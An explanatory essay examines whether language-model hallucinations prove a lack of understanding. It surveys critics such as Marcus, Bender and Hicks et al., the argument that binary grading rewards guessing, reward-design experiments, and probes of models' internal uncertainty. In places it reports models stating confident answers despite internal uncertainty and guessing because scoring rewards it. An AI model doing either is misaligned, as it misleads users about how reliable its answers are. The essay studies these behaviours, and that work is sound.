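# Do hallucinations prove that language models lack understanding?

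## The argument from hallucination to a lack of understanding, and who makes it

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. These models run chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and they sometimes state plausible falsehoods as fact. Most people who write about AI call such a falsehood a hallucination. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* describes how, in 2023, a lawyer who used ChatGPT to research a legal brief cited court cases that did not exist.

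Many people take an episode like that as proof that the program understands nothing. They reason that anyone who knew what a court case was would not invent one and cite it to a judge. Critics of language models have put the point more carefully, and some of them are making a different point.

### How developers make a model

Developers build a model in two stages. The first, pretraining, uses a very large collection of text, which for ChatGPT included billions of pages from the internet. Software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position the model assigns a probability to every token that might follow. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that did follow. In symbols, it increases the sum of log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁) over the whole collection, where wₜ is the token at position t. No term in that sum depends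 on whether the text is true, so a false sentence that many people have written counts for more than a true one that nobody has written.

This stage produces a base model, which continues text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into a better one, often by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. When a user types a question, the finished model computes probabilities for the next token, the software picks one of the likely candidates, and the cycle repeats. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one.

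A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, meaning that a fraction p of the answers it gives with confidence p are right. Suppose it answers 100 questions with 70% confidence and gets 70 right. It is perfectly calibrated at that level, but it has still given 30 wrong answers. If it states those 30 without indicating its 30% doubt, they are hallucinations. So a model can measure its own uncertainty accurately and still hallucinate.

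### What "understanding" can mean

People in this debate use "understanding" to mean at least four different things. One is grounding, a connection between words and the things outside language that they refer to. Someone who had memorized a Hungarian dictionary written entirely in Hungarian, without learning what any word in it refers to, would lack grounding. Another is a world model, an internal representation of things and their relations that a system can update and reason with, as the reader of a novel keeps track of who is in the room and who has the money. A third is telling true from false, which means having some internal difference between what is true and what only sounds right. A fourth is reliable reasoning, which means consistently drawing the conclusions that follow.

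A person can have one of these kinds of understanding without another. A liar can tell true from false perfectly well, and a historian can have a rich and accurate picture of Roman Britain and still argue badly from it. An invented court case counts most directly against a model's ability to tell true from false, and somewhat less directly against its world model. It has almost no bearing on grounding, because a system with no grounding could be accurate if it copied accurate text, and an eyewitness, whose knowledge is fully grounded, can still make things up.

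### Three claims that people run together

The popular argument is that hallucinations are evidence that models do not understand. The economist DeLong (2026) makes it in *Please*. After a chatbot listed a nonexistent second volume of a fantasy series and supplied a plot summary for it, DeLong concluded that language models are "compressed correlation engines, not minds". Fabrication is evidence for this conclusion only if it is more likely from a system without understanding than from one with it, that is, if P(fabrication | no understanding) exceeds P(fabrication | understanding). The larger the ratio of the first to the second, the stronger the evidence. Fabrication would be proof only if P(fabrication | understanding) were zero, meaning that a system with understanding would never fabricate. That is a much stronger assumption, and people who use the argument rarely defend it.

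The explanation claim instead starts from the premise that models do not understand and uses it to explain why they hallucinate. Inferring a cause from its effect is legitimate, but the inference is only as good as the case against rival causes. Researchers at OpenAI, for example, propose that models guess because training and testing reward guessing. The explanation claim also needs support beyond the hallucinations themselves, because if they are the only evidence that models lack understanding, the two claims together are circular.

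According to the indifference claim, the same process produces true and false outputs, and it is indifferent to truth. A hallucination is then not a malfunction, because the model is doing what it always does. This claim conflicts with the evidence claim, though people often offer the two together as if each strengthened the other. If a true sentence and a false one have the same origin, the false one reveals nothing about the model that the true one did not. The case against understanding then depends on the nature of the process, which one would have to establish by studying the process itself.

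### Marcus: no world model, and therefore hallucination

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, has warned about hallucination in neural networks since 2001. His favorite example is a chatbot's false statement, sent to him by a reader in 2023, that he owned a pet chicken named Henrietta. In *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton’s weakest argument*, Marcus guesses that the model may have confused him with Gary Oswalt, an illustrator who had worked on a book called *Henrietta Gets a Nest*.

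Two years later Harry Shearer, an American actor who voices many characters in *The Simpsons*, sent Marcus an AI-written biography of himself. In *Why DO large language models hallucinate?*, Marcus went through the errors. The biography described Shearer as British, falsely connected him to *Jaws*, and named his *This Is Spinal Tap* character David Stanhill instead of Derek Smalls. Much of the rest was right, which made the errors harder to spot.

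Marcus compares the process to Mad Libs, the game in which players fill blanks in a ready-made sentence, here roughly "[person] is a [nationality] [profession] known for [work]". Shearer belongs to groups, such as comedians and actors, that include many Britons, so the word "British" often appears near words like those in his biography, and the model fills the blank with it. Invented references arise in the same way. The model gets the form of a citation right and fills in a title, a journal and page numbers that fit the form. This explanation of the two errors is conjecture, since Marcus did not trace what happened inside either model. It does fit the pattern of the errors well, because the false details are nearly always of the right type, such as a nationality where a nationality belongs.

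What gives the Shearer case its force is how easy the facts were to find. Shearer's birthplace is on the first screen of his Wikipedia page, and the model had almost certainly processed that page in training. Marcus also cites a benchmark of 60 questions about CNN articles, in which the models had the articles in front of them and still hallucinated at rates between 15% and 60%. Ignorance cannot be the whole story if the answer is in the prompt. (The figures are from 2025 and tell us little about the rates of late 2026.)

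Marcus argued in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* in June 2025 that language models hallucinate because they lack a world model, which is a persistent, stable and updatable internal representation of some set of entities. An ant has one, since it keeps track of its position as it wanders and can head straight home. A video game has one too, as does any ordinary chess program, which stores the position of every piece and updates it after each move. Marcus grants that language models hold a great deal of knowledge, in some respects more than any human. But nobody can point to where a language model keeps everything about Harry Shearer, or to the procedure that updates it. The model reconstructs Shearer afresh each time from scattered bits of text, so it describes him as American one day and British another.

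This is the explanation claim, and Marcus also has evidence for it besides hallucinations. ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen cannot jump over a knight, then tried to jump a queen over a piece in an actual game. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher got OpenAI's o3, then a new model, to make illegal moves within four to six moves. A player with a stable representation of the board would not do this, and reciting a rule and then breaking it is better evidence against a world model than any number of hallucinations like the invented chicken. The weakness of this evidence is its age, since the games date from the first half of 2025 or earlier.

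It is also unclear how much Marcus's definition demands. If a world model has to be an explicit record that an engineer can locate and inspect, language models lack one by design, but it is not obvious that human brains have one either. If it only has to be stable and serve the right function, researchers have to investigate whether language models have one. Marcus acknowledges one solid result of that kind, a representation of the board in a model that played Othello, and wrote that he knew of no others. He also concedes that almost any model might qualify if the term is read broadly enough.

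Marcus states the argument most compactly in *Humans versus Machines*. He says language models hallucinate because they do not know the difference between truth and falsehood, have no reliable reasoning process to guarantee their inferences, and cannot check their own work against the facts. He adds that everything a model outputs, true or false, comes from the same statistical reconstruction of likely words. He argues that this would yield some errors even if the training data were perfect, because the process that lets a model generalize to new sentences also produces false ones. Marcus therefore makes both the indifference claim and the explanation claim in the same paragraph.

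The three causes can be tested in different ways. A model's output alone cannot settle whether it registers the difference between true and false, because that is a question about its internal state. Fact-checking has changed since Marcus wrote, because many chatbots can now search the web. He considers this a partial workaround and holds that the model on its own has not changed. On reasoning, he asks for a guarantee, a standard most people would not meet.

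Marcus treats hallucination as evidence in his reply to Hinton, the neural network pioneer, who had defended the models on the ground that people confabulate too. Marcus writes that failures such as "regular but unpredictable hallucinations" show that language models are mere approximators without common sense. A few paragraphs earlier, he uses the lack of understanding to explain the hallucinations, saying that the models hallucinate because their understanding is "at best superficial". He does not separate the two claims, perhaps because he has independent grounds for doubting the models' world model.

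In the same reply, Marcus allows that one might attribute "some shallow level of understanding" to language models, and says that the term is not perfectly well defined. He denies that they have deep understanding, by which he means a grasp of time, space, causality, objects and people that a system can reason with. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, he said that a test he proposed in 2014 could change his mind. A system would watch a new film, build a model of what is going on, and answer questions about why the characters did what they did or why a line is funny. So on his account hallucination is one symptom among several, and its disappearance would not by itself convince him.

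Marcus has kept to this position in his recent writing, with some concessions. In December 2025 he complained, in Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), that developers instruct models not to hallucinate and "they hallucinate anyway". The clearest use in 2026 of hallucination as evidence against understanding came in March, in his article *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*. *MIRAGE* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) had reported that leading models readily describe images they were not given, including medical findings, and that one model ranked first on a chest X-ray benchmark without seeing any X-rays. Marcus took this to show that the models do not understand the visual world. But part of the result reflects on the benchmark, because the wording of the questions must reveal a lot about the answers if a model can score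 that well without the images. Describing a missing image also shows only that the model failed to register that it was missing, which leaves open how well the model interprets images it is given.

In April, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus praised Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code and credited its success to the conventional, rule-based code wrapped around the language model. A day later, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he called the agent impressive but still not to be trusted. He is therefore criticizing the language model by itself, and good results from a larger system with tools and checkers do not refute him.

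That distinction mattered again in November, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers. On November 13, in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) had written that studies bore out his warnings about reliability, though there was an argument that things were improving. On November 22, in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" and stressed the months of human guidance behind it. As far as he could tell, current AI could not have done it alone. The proof is hard to reconcile with the view that language models cannot reason at all. It is less of a problem for Marcus's narrower complaint, because Lean, a proof-checking program, guaranteed that each step was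 correct, and Lean is exactly the kind of symbolic tool he has been recommending.

### Bender: form without meaning

Emily M. Bender, a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington, does not make the argument from hallucination, though she is the other critic people most often associate with it. She has denied that language models understand since a 2020 paper she wrote with Alexander Koller, and her reason is what the models learn from.

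Bender (2026) summarizes the reasoning in *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, a set of lecture slides. A language is a system of signs, each pairing a form (the sound or the string of letters) with a meaning. Language models train by predicting strings, so they receive only form and can learn only patterns in form. In her view, the comparison with children fails because a child learns to speak among other people, in shared situations where it can work out what they are trying to convey.

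Bender and Koller illustrated this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, exchange messages by telegraph through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands or anything on them, but it is very good at spotting patterns and eventually learns to predict how one speaker will answer the other. It then cuts the cable and takes that speaker's place. The deception works for small talk. But when an angry bear approaches the remaining islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

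The octopus's eventual failure serves to make the conclusion vivid, but the octopus had no access to meaning during the months of convincing small talk either. By the same reasoning, a language model that never stated a falsehood would understand no more than one that often did. Bender and Inie (2026) state explicitly in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* that even flawless performance of a task people associate with intelligence would not make a system intelligent. Saying that Bender takes hallucinations to prove a lack of understanding therefore misstates her view. Her argument is about grounding, the one of the four senses to which false statements are least relevant.

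The phrase "stochastic parrots", from a 2021 paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, reflects the same line of thought. It refers to systems that string words together by probability with no reference to meaning. Others often treat it as a forecast of what such systems will be unable to do, as the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) did when he joked about it in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Bender had written in May 2026 that the phrase is a description and not an empirical hypothesis. If so, it can't be refuted by a great proof or confirmed by a hallucination. One can still ask whether the description is accurate. Many models now train on images as well as text, so the premise that they receive only linguistic form no longer holds for all of them, whatever one thinks images add to meaning.

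Bender also rejects the word "hallucination". She and Nanna Inie, who studies human cognition and technology at the IT University of Copenhagen, list "hallucinating" among the terms that companies use to make their products seem human. They object equally to saying that a system "makes up" facts or makes "mistakes". They argue that a word for a mental failure implies the matching ability. Saying that a program ignored something, for example, suggests that it could have paid attention. They cite the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 about researchers who named the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". He advised them to name it "G0034" and then see whether they could convince anybody that it implemented some part of understanding. Bender and Inie want writers to describe what people use a system for, what they put in and what comes out. They also worry that treating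 the system as an agent lets the people who built it avoid responsibility for what it produces.

People who cite hallucinations as evidence that language models lack understanding treat a false statement as a failed attempt to say something true. Bender's view is very different, because she holds that the model made no such attempt.

### Hicks, Humphries and Slater: indifference to truth

The plainest defense of the indifference claim is *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a 2024 paper in *Ethics and Information Technology* by Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow. They take the word "bullshit" from Harry Frankfurt, who made it a technical term. In a passage quoted in a Language Log post about the paper, also titled *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt distinguishes the bullshitter from the liar. A liar misrepresents the facts or his beliefs about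 them, while a bullshitter may well be saying something true but hides that he does not care whether it is.

In their article for Scientific American, the three contrast this with a real hallucination. Macbeth sees a dagger that is not there because his eyesight, which normally connects him to the world, has failed. They argue that ChatGPT has no such connection. Its goal is to produce humanlike text, and nothing in the process checks whether the text is true. They conclude that the model is bullshitting "even when it says true things", and that there is strong reason to doubt that it understands. Here again the doubt is based on how the model works, and its false statements only draw attention to that.

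The word they prefer, "bullshit", also raises a difficulty. Not caring about the truth is an attitude, and it is odd to ascribe an attitude to a program while warning, as they do, against treating chatbots like people. They respond by distinguishing hard bullshit, which involves an intention to mislead the audience about what one is up to, from soft bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for truth. A thing that cannot be concerned about anything meets the second definition. They are confident only that ChatGPT produces the soft kind. In *Correction*, a notice that amends the paper's wording, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) repeat that they are not sure chatbots have any intentions.

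A more serious gap in the argument is the step from the training goal to its result. Pretraining has no term for truth, but storing facts helps a model predict text. A model that has stored Shearer's birthplace will predict the next word of many articles about him better than one that has not. Training that doesn't directly reward truth might therefore still produce a system with some internal record of what is true. Hicks and his coauthors write that there is "not much reason" to think that a model's outputs connect to any internal representation. That is an empirical claim, and a list of false outputs does not establish it. They also say little about post-training, where they mention human trainers judging whether the output is sensible speech. Developers can reward other things at that stage, including correct answers, and how readily a model makes up answers may depend a good deal on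 what they reward.

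## Hallucination as guessing that training and testing reward

The most developed account of how rewards produce hallucinations is *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech. It compares a language model to a student who bluffs on a hard exam question because a blank earns nothing and a bluff might earn something. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

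They argue that pretraining leaves a model prone to errors even if every sentence in the training data is true. Post-training, they argue, fails to remove these errors because the tests that matter most to developers reward guessing.

### Why pretraining leaves errors

The argument about pretraining starts from a simpler task than writing, which is judging whether a piece of text is valid. Take all the plausible strings of some kind, such as sentences that state a person's birthday, and divide them into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Then build a test in which half the items are valid strings, drawn as often as they occur in the training data, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every string. Count its verdict as "valid" if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and as "error"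 otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that for any base model and any error-free training data,

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, err_iiv is the fraction of test items it misclassifies ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and |V| is the number of valid strings. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the strings it rates above the threshold and their total probability in the training data.

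The proof considers the two ways a model can fail the test, accepting errors and rejecting valid strings. Suppose the model accepts a fraction a of the errors. Each of these has a probability above the threshold, 1/|E|, so together they make up at least a fraction a of what the model writes. Suppose also that the valid strings it rejects make up a fraction r of the training data. If δ is small, strings below the threshold must make up about the same fraction of what the model writes. Valid strings can account for at most |V|/|E| of this output, since there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest are errors. The model's error rate is therefore at least a + r minus the two correction terms, δ and |V|/|E|. The sum a + r is twice the rate of misjudgment because errors and valid strings each make up half the test.

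For birthdays, the term |V|/|E| is well under 1%, since each person has 364 wrong birthdays and one right one. The term δ is also small. If a model gave too little total probability to the strings above the threshold, multiplying all their probabilities by the same constant would improve its predictions, and pretraining should already have made such a simple improvement. A small δ is a weaker condition than full calibration because it concerns only one threshold. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 show that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and became less so after reinforcement learning.

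A calibrated base model must therefore make errors wherever it can't tell valid strings from invalid ones. A model could avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know", but it would then imitate its training data badly, because people who mention a birthday in that data usually state it.

### Facts that appear once

The theory estimates a minimum error rate for facts that follow no pattern. Nothing else about a person predicts their birthday, so a model that has never seen the date can only guess. To estimate how often this will happen, Kalai and colleagues use the singleton rate, the fraction of training examples whose fact appears exactly once in the data. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 were the only one of their species, then about 20% of the birds they record next should belong to species not yet on the list. Similarly, suppose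 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, and people ask about each birthday as often as it appears there. Then about 20% of birthday questions will concern someone whose birthday the model has never seen, and a base model should get at least about 20% of all birthday questions wrong.

The full theorem includes correction terms. With N training examples and a singleton rate of sr, the error rate on birthdays is at least sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ, with probability at least 99%. For a calibrated model with 100 million examples and a singleton rate of 20%, this lower bound is 18%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model has an error rate of about the singleton rate, so the bound is close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve.

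Kalai and colleagues hold that, contrary to many headlines, hallucination is inevitable only for base models, and only because pretraining pushes them toward calibration. After pretraining, developers can build a system that abstains whenever it lacks an answer. Even a database of stored questions and answers can do that. Such a system would no longer match the distribution of its training text, but an assistant doesn't need to match it.

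### Poor models, and what the theory leaves open

Kalai and colleagues agree with Marcus that errors would remain even if the training data were perfect. But the singleton rate does not explain Marcus's best example, Harry Shearer's birthplace. That fact appears many times in the training data, and Kalai and colleagues write that large models seldom make errors about facts that people mention often.

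Their theory attributes errors of that sort to a separate cause, which they call poor models. A model is poor in this sense if it is of a type that cannot represent the relevant pattern, or if it could but has not learned the pattern well. Trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", a trigram model uses only "out of" in both cases. It cannot distinguish the prompt that should continue with "her mind" from the one that should continue with "his mind", so it must be wrong at least half the time. A more recent example is counting the Ds in DEEPSEEK, which is hard partly because the models receive the word as a few multi-letter tokens. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter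 by letter and correctly counted one.

A system without the kind of world model Marcus asks for could well count as a poor model. His explanation may therefore be right about some hallucinations while guessing accounts for others. A birthday that appears once in the data is a very different case from a famous actor's nationality. Kalai and colleagues also list other causes, including falsehoods in the training data, questions unlike anything in it, and problems that no computer can feasibly solve, such as decrypting a well-encrypted message.

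The theory doesn't depend on whether a model understands anything. The inequality holds for any base model, whatever goes on inside it, so we should expect errors like the birthday one whether or not the model understands birthdays. The theory also simplifies a good deal. It counts a biography with one false date and a biography with ten as one error each, and it ignores cases where the answer depends on something the user meant but didn't write.

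### Why abstaining loses

Post-training could in principle teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues think that binary grading discourages this. Binary grading gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model's best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing has the higher average score as long as p is above zero.

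"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten widely used benchmarks, covering science questions, mathematics, programming and general instructions. Nine use binary grading and give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers on a scale from 1 to 10, and its rubric suggests that an abstention may score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

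Suppose a model takes a test of 1,000 questions. It knows 600 of the answers, and the other 400 questions ask for birthdays it doesn't know. If it guesses at all 400, it will get about one right (400/365 ≈ 1.1) and state about 399 false birthdays, for a score of about 601. If it abstains on those questions, it will score 600, about one point less.

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose confidence targets. The instructions for each question would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, where t might be 75%, and would state that a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points while an abstention costs nothing. The average score for answering is then p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t), which is positive only when p is greater than t. A target of 75% implies a penalty of 3 points (the preprint prints it as 2, but 0.75/0.25 is 3). This reverses the result of the example:

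| What the model does with the 400 unknown birthdays | Binary grading | 75% confidence target |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses | about 601 | about −596 |
| Abstains | 600 | 600 |

Some exams have long penalized wrong answers, and researchers have built many tests of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues go further and argue that the penalties have to go into the main benchmarks, which determine leaderboard rankings. A separate hallucination test has little influence if developers can gain more on other benchmarks from a model that guesses.

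OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. Binary grading, which counts only correct answers, would rank o4-mini first and hide the fact that it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. The comparison can't show what made the newer model more cautious, because the two models differ in other ways.

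OpenAI acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations, because a developer has to choose or train a model with the scores in mind. Reinforcement learning can encourage guessing more directly. In this form of post-training, a model tries many answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. For mathematics and other questions with a checkable answer, the standard reward is one for a right answer and zero for anything else, so the training itself uses binary grading.

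### Experiments with singletons and rewards

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory of pretraining by controlling how often each fact appeared in the data. They first trained very simple models, which predict each item in a list from the one before it, on lists of film facts (actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year). As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. This smaller rise is compatible with the theory, which subtracts miscalibration from the minimum error rate, because the models also became less calibrated as singletons increased.

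They then fine-tuned four small language models on invented biographies. In one, T5-small, repeating 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucination by roughly 40%, with little change in how accurately the model completed prompts about the same facts. The repetition made the model overconfident about those examples and so worse calibrated, a trade-off the theory predicts. But in the two GPT-2 models, repetition late in training increased hallucination, while repetition at the start reduced it by 8–10%. The theory does not explain why the timing matters. Kalai and his coauthor Santosh Vempala appear to have reviewed the paper, judging by the initials and employers it lists, so the experiment is not an entirely independent test of their theory.

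Two other groups tested the claim about rewards. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) asked a model to state a confidence q, between 0 and 1, with each answer. They gave it the usual one point for a right answer, then subtracted (1 − q)² if the answer was right or q² if it was wrong. A wrong answer given with complete confidence therefore scored −1. If the true probability of being right is p, the average reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². The model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its real chance of being right.

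They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model, on questions that came with background paragraphs, some of which they had removed. With the ordinary binary reward, it got 63.0% right and had a calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, of 0.37. With the new reward it got 62.1% right and the calibration error fell to 0.03. So honest confidence cost almost nothing in accuracy on that task. On six other sets of questions, the binary reward raised the calibration error from the base model's 0.40 to 0.46, and the new reward lowered it to 0.21. That is still large. (The base model's high figure does not contradict Kalai and colleagues, because it concerns confidence stated in words, and their claim concerns the probabilities that the model computes.)

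In the newest experiment, *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to abstain by giving a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and some value c in between for "I don't know". This is the confidence-target rule on a different scale, with c in place of t. The method often failed with standard training methods. In a maze game, models given c = 0.1 almost never took the safe option, while models given c = 0.3 or more soon took it every time and stopped trying to solve the maze. A small language model trained on mathematics problems with c = 0.4 also ended up always abstaining.

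According to Arora and colleagues, the collapse happens because a model that abstains nearly every time produces almost no right answers for training to reinforce, so the pressure to solve problems fades to nothing. They propose maximizing (1 − c)·log P(right) + c·log P(not wrong) instead. The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so the pressure to get some answers right never disappears.

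On AIME, a hard mathematics competition, a model with 4 billion parameters trained this way got 79.1% of its answers wrong when told to always attempt an answer, and 8.9% when told to avoid guessing. The share it got right fell by only 3.1 percentage points. Although it was trained only on mathematics, more cautious instructions also made it abstain more appropriately on unanswerable questions about history, medicine and geography. This is good evidence that rewards can produce or remove a lot of guessing. But the models were small, and Arora and colleagues did not test programming agents or other long tasks.

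### How often current models guess

*AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Artificial Analysis' benchmark of difficult factual questions, provides independent figures for late 2026. It defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. The rate therefore measures what a model does when it doesn't have the answer, and a model that always abstained would score a perfect 0%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%.

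The most accurate model on the benchmark is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which answers 68% of the questions correctly. The benchmark also gives a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, on which Gemini 4 Carbon leads Fable 5.1 by 54 to 46. These figures imply that Carbon gets about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, while Fable 5.1 gets about 22% wrong. Fable 5.1's hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it doesn't answer correctly, is therefore nearly 70%. Binary grading would still put Fable 5.1 nine points ahead of Carbon, because it scores a wrong answer the same as no answer.

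Net scores have improved a lot in a year, even though the current version of the benchmark is harder because it leaves out questions that most models had come to answer correctly. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above 0 on the first version. Google's change is especially large. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88% on the earlier version, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Carbon's accuracy is not much higher, so most of the difference comes from how it handles questions it can't answer.

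A newer model can guess more than its predecessor. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it has to answer from memory. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. Developers can evidently make a model guess more or less often, much as we would expect from Kalai and colleagues' account.

### Whether anyone wants a model that abstains

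Changing the benchmarks may not be enough, because the people who use and sell language models may not want one that often declines to answer. The cautious model that Arora and colleagues trained made few errors on AIME, but it must have abstained on more than 70% of the problems. A student who wants help with homework may prefer a doubtful answer to none. A company that fears losing that student to a rival whose model answers more often has a reason to let its own model keep guessing, however the benchmarks are scored.

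If this is right, Kalai and colleagues have put too much of the blame on benchmarks. Their more general point would still hold, since customers who prefer confident answers also reward guessing. No single threshold suits every use, because a wrong guess about a film does little harm, while a wrong guess about a drug dose could kill someone. Stating the threshold in the prompt would let one model handle both, and the model trained by Arora and colleagues already changes its behavior in response to such instructions.

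A threshold is useful, however, only if the model has some internal measure of how likely it is to be right. Anthropic reported "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. That description makes sense only if the uncertainty was present in the model but missing from its answer.

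## Whether models register what they know and do not know

Marcus's claim that language models do not know the difference between truth and falsehood is about their internal state, which a false answer does not reveal. Two models might cite the same invented court case for different reasons. One might register no difference between real and invented cases, while the other might compute everything it needs to tell them apart, but its training never made it act on the difference.

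Researchers have three main ways to tell whether a model registers what it does and does not know. They can ask the model how confident it is, compare its answers when they repeat a question, or read its internal state.

### Asking, repeating and reading

The simplest way to find out whether a model registers what it knows is to ask it. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had models answer questions and then estimate the probability that each of their own answers was true. These probabilities were fairly well calibrated for large models and suitably worded questions.

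The second method, semantic entropy, needs no self-report. It measures how much repeated answers vary in meaning, and a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues made it widely known. In its simplest form, a researcher samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes −Σ p(c) log p(c), where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. Suppose a model says six times that George Eliot wrote *Middlemarch* and four times that Mary Ann Evans did. Both names refer to the same woman, so all ten answers form a single group and the entropy is 0. DeepSeek-V3's three attempts at Kalai's birthday produced three different dates. Each group has a share of 1/3, so the entropy is log 3, or about 1.1, the highest value three answers can give. The method cannot detect a false answer that the model repeats every time, because those answers also score 0.

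In the third method, researchers run a model on many questions, record its internal state, and train a probe to predict from that state whether each answer is right. If the probe succeeds on questions it was not trained on, the internal state contained information about the reliability of the answers.

A common score for all three methods is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reviewed published results on factual questions and found that most scores fell between 0.70 and 0.85. Farquhar's semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task.

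A recent probe does about as well or better. It uses attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (van Dijk, 2026) measured how concentrated those weights were in three small models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. The probe's AUROC was about 0.9 on TruthfulQA, 0.84 on TriviaQA's trivia questions, and 0.78 to 0.80 on questions that require combining several facts. On school mathematics it ranged from 0.77 to 0.95, depending on the model. Simple clues like answer length did little better than chance.

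If models registered no difference between their right and wrong answers, all these figures would be near 0.5. But a probe can score well without detecting truth. It might learn that the model usually gets questions about obscure people wrong, which helps predict errors but is a fact about the questions. One way to check for this is to test the probe on a new subject.

### Probes often fail on new subjects

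The evidence here is much weaker. Van Dijk notes that probes that read a model's internal state often pick up patterns specific to one task and generalize poorly to others. His figures come from probes trained and tested on the same dataset, so they don't show whether those probes would generalize.

In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) tested probes on 16 open models, using statements about the locations of cities, the uses of drugs and the meanings of words. Common probes did not find a reliable signal of truth that carried over from one setting to another, and in some settings they did worse than asking the model.

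Existing probes may transfer poorly partly because of how they classify statements. Most of them sort every statement into true or false, but a model has no information for or against some statements, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate," which uses two invented names. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that models encode a third signal for such statements, distinct from the signals for true and false. They also found that truth and falsehood are not simply opposite ends of one scale. A probe that assumes they are will misread some of the model's signals, so poor transfer does not prove that a general signal is absent.

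Yona and colleagues doubt that better probes will solve the problem. They distinguish calibration from discrimination, the ability to tell which answers are wrong. A model that gave every answer the same 60% confidence would be perfectly calibrated if 60% of its answers were right, but nobody could use its confidence to pick out the errors.

They also simulate how many right answers a model must withhold when its confidence signal is poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. A model with an error rate of 25% and a confidence signal with an AUROC of 0.71 has to withhold 52% of its right answers to bring its error rate down to 5% by abstaining. With an AUROC of 0.85 it still withholds about 28%, and the share falls below 5% only at 0.95 or more. They know of no method that reaches an AUROC of 0.95 on questions that depend on stored knowledge.

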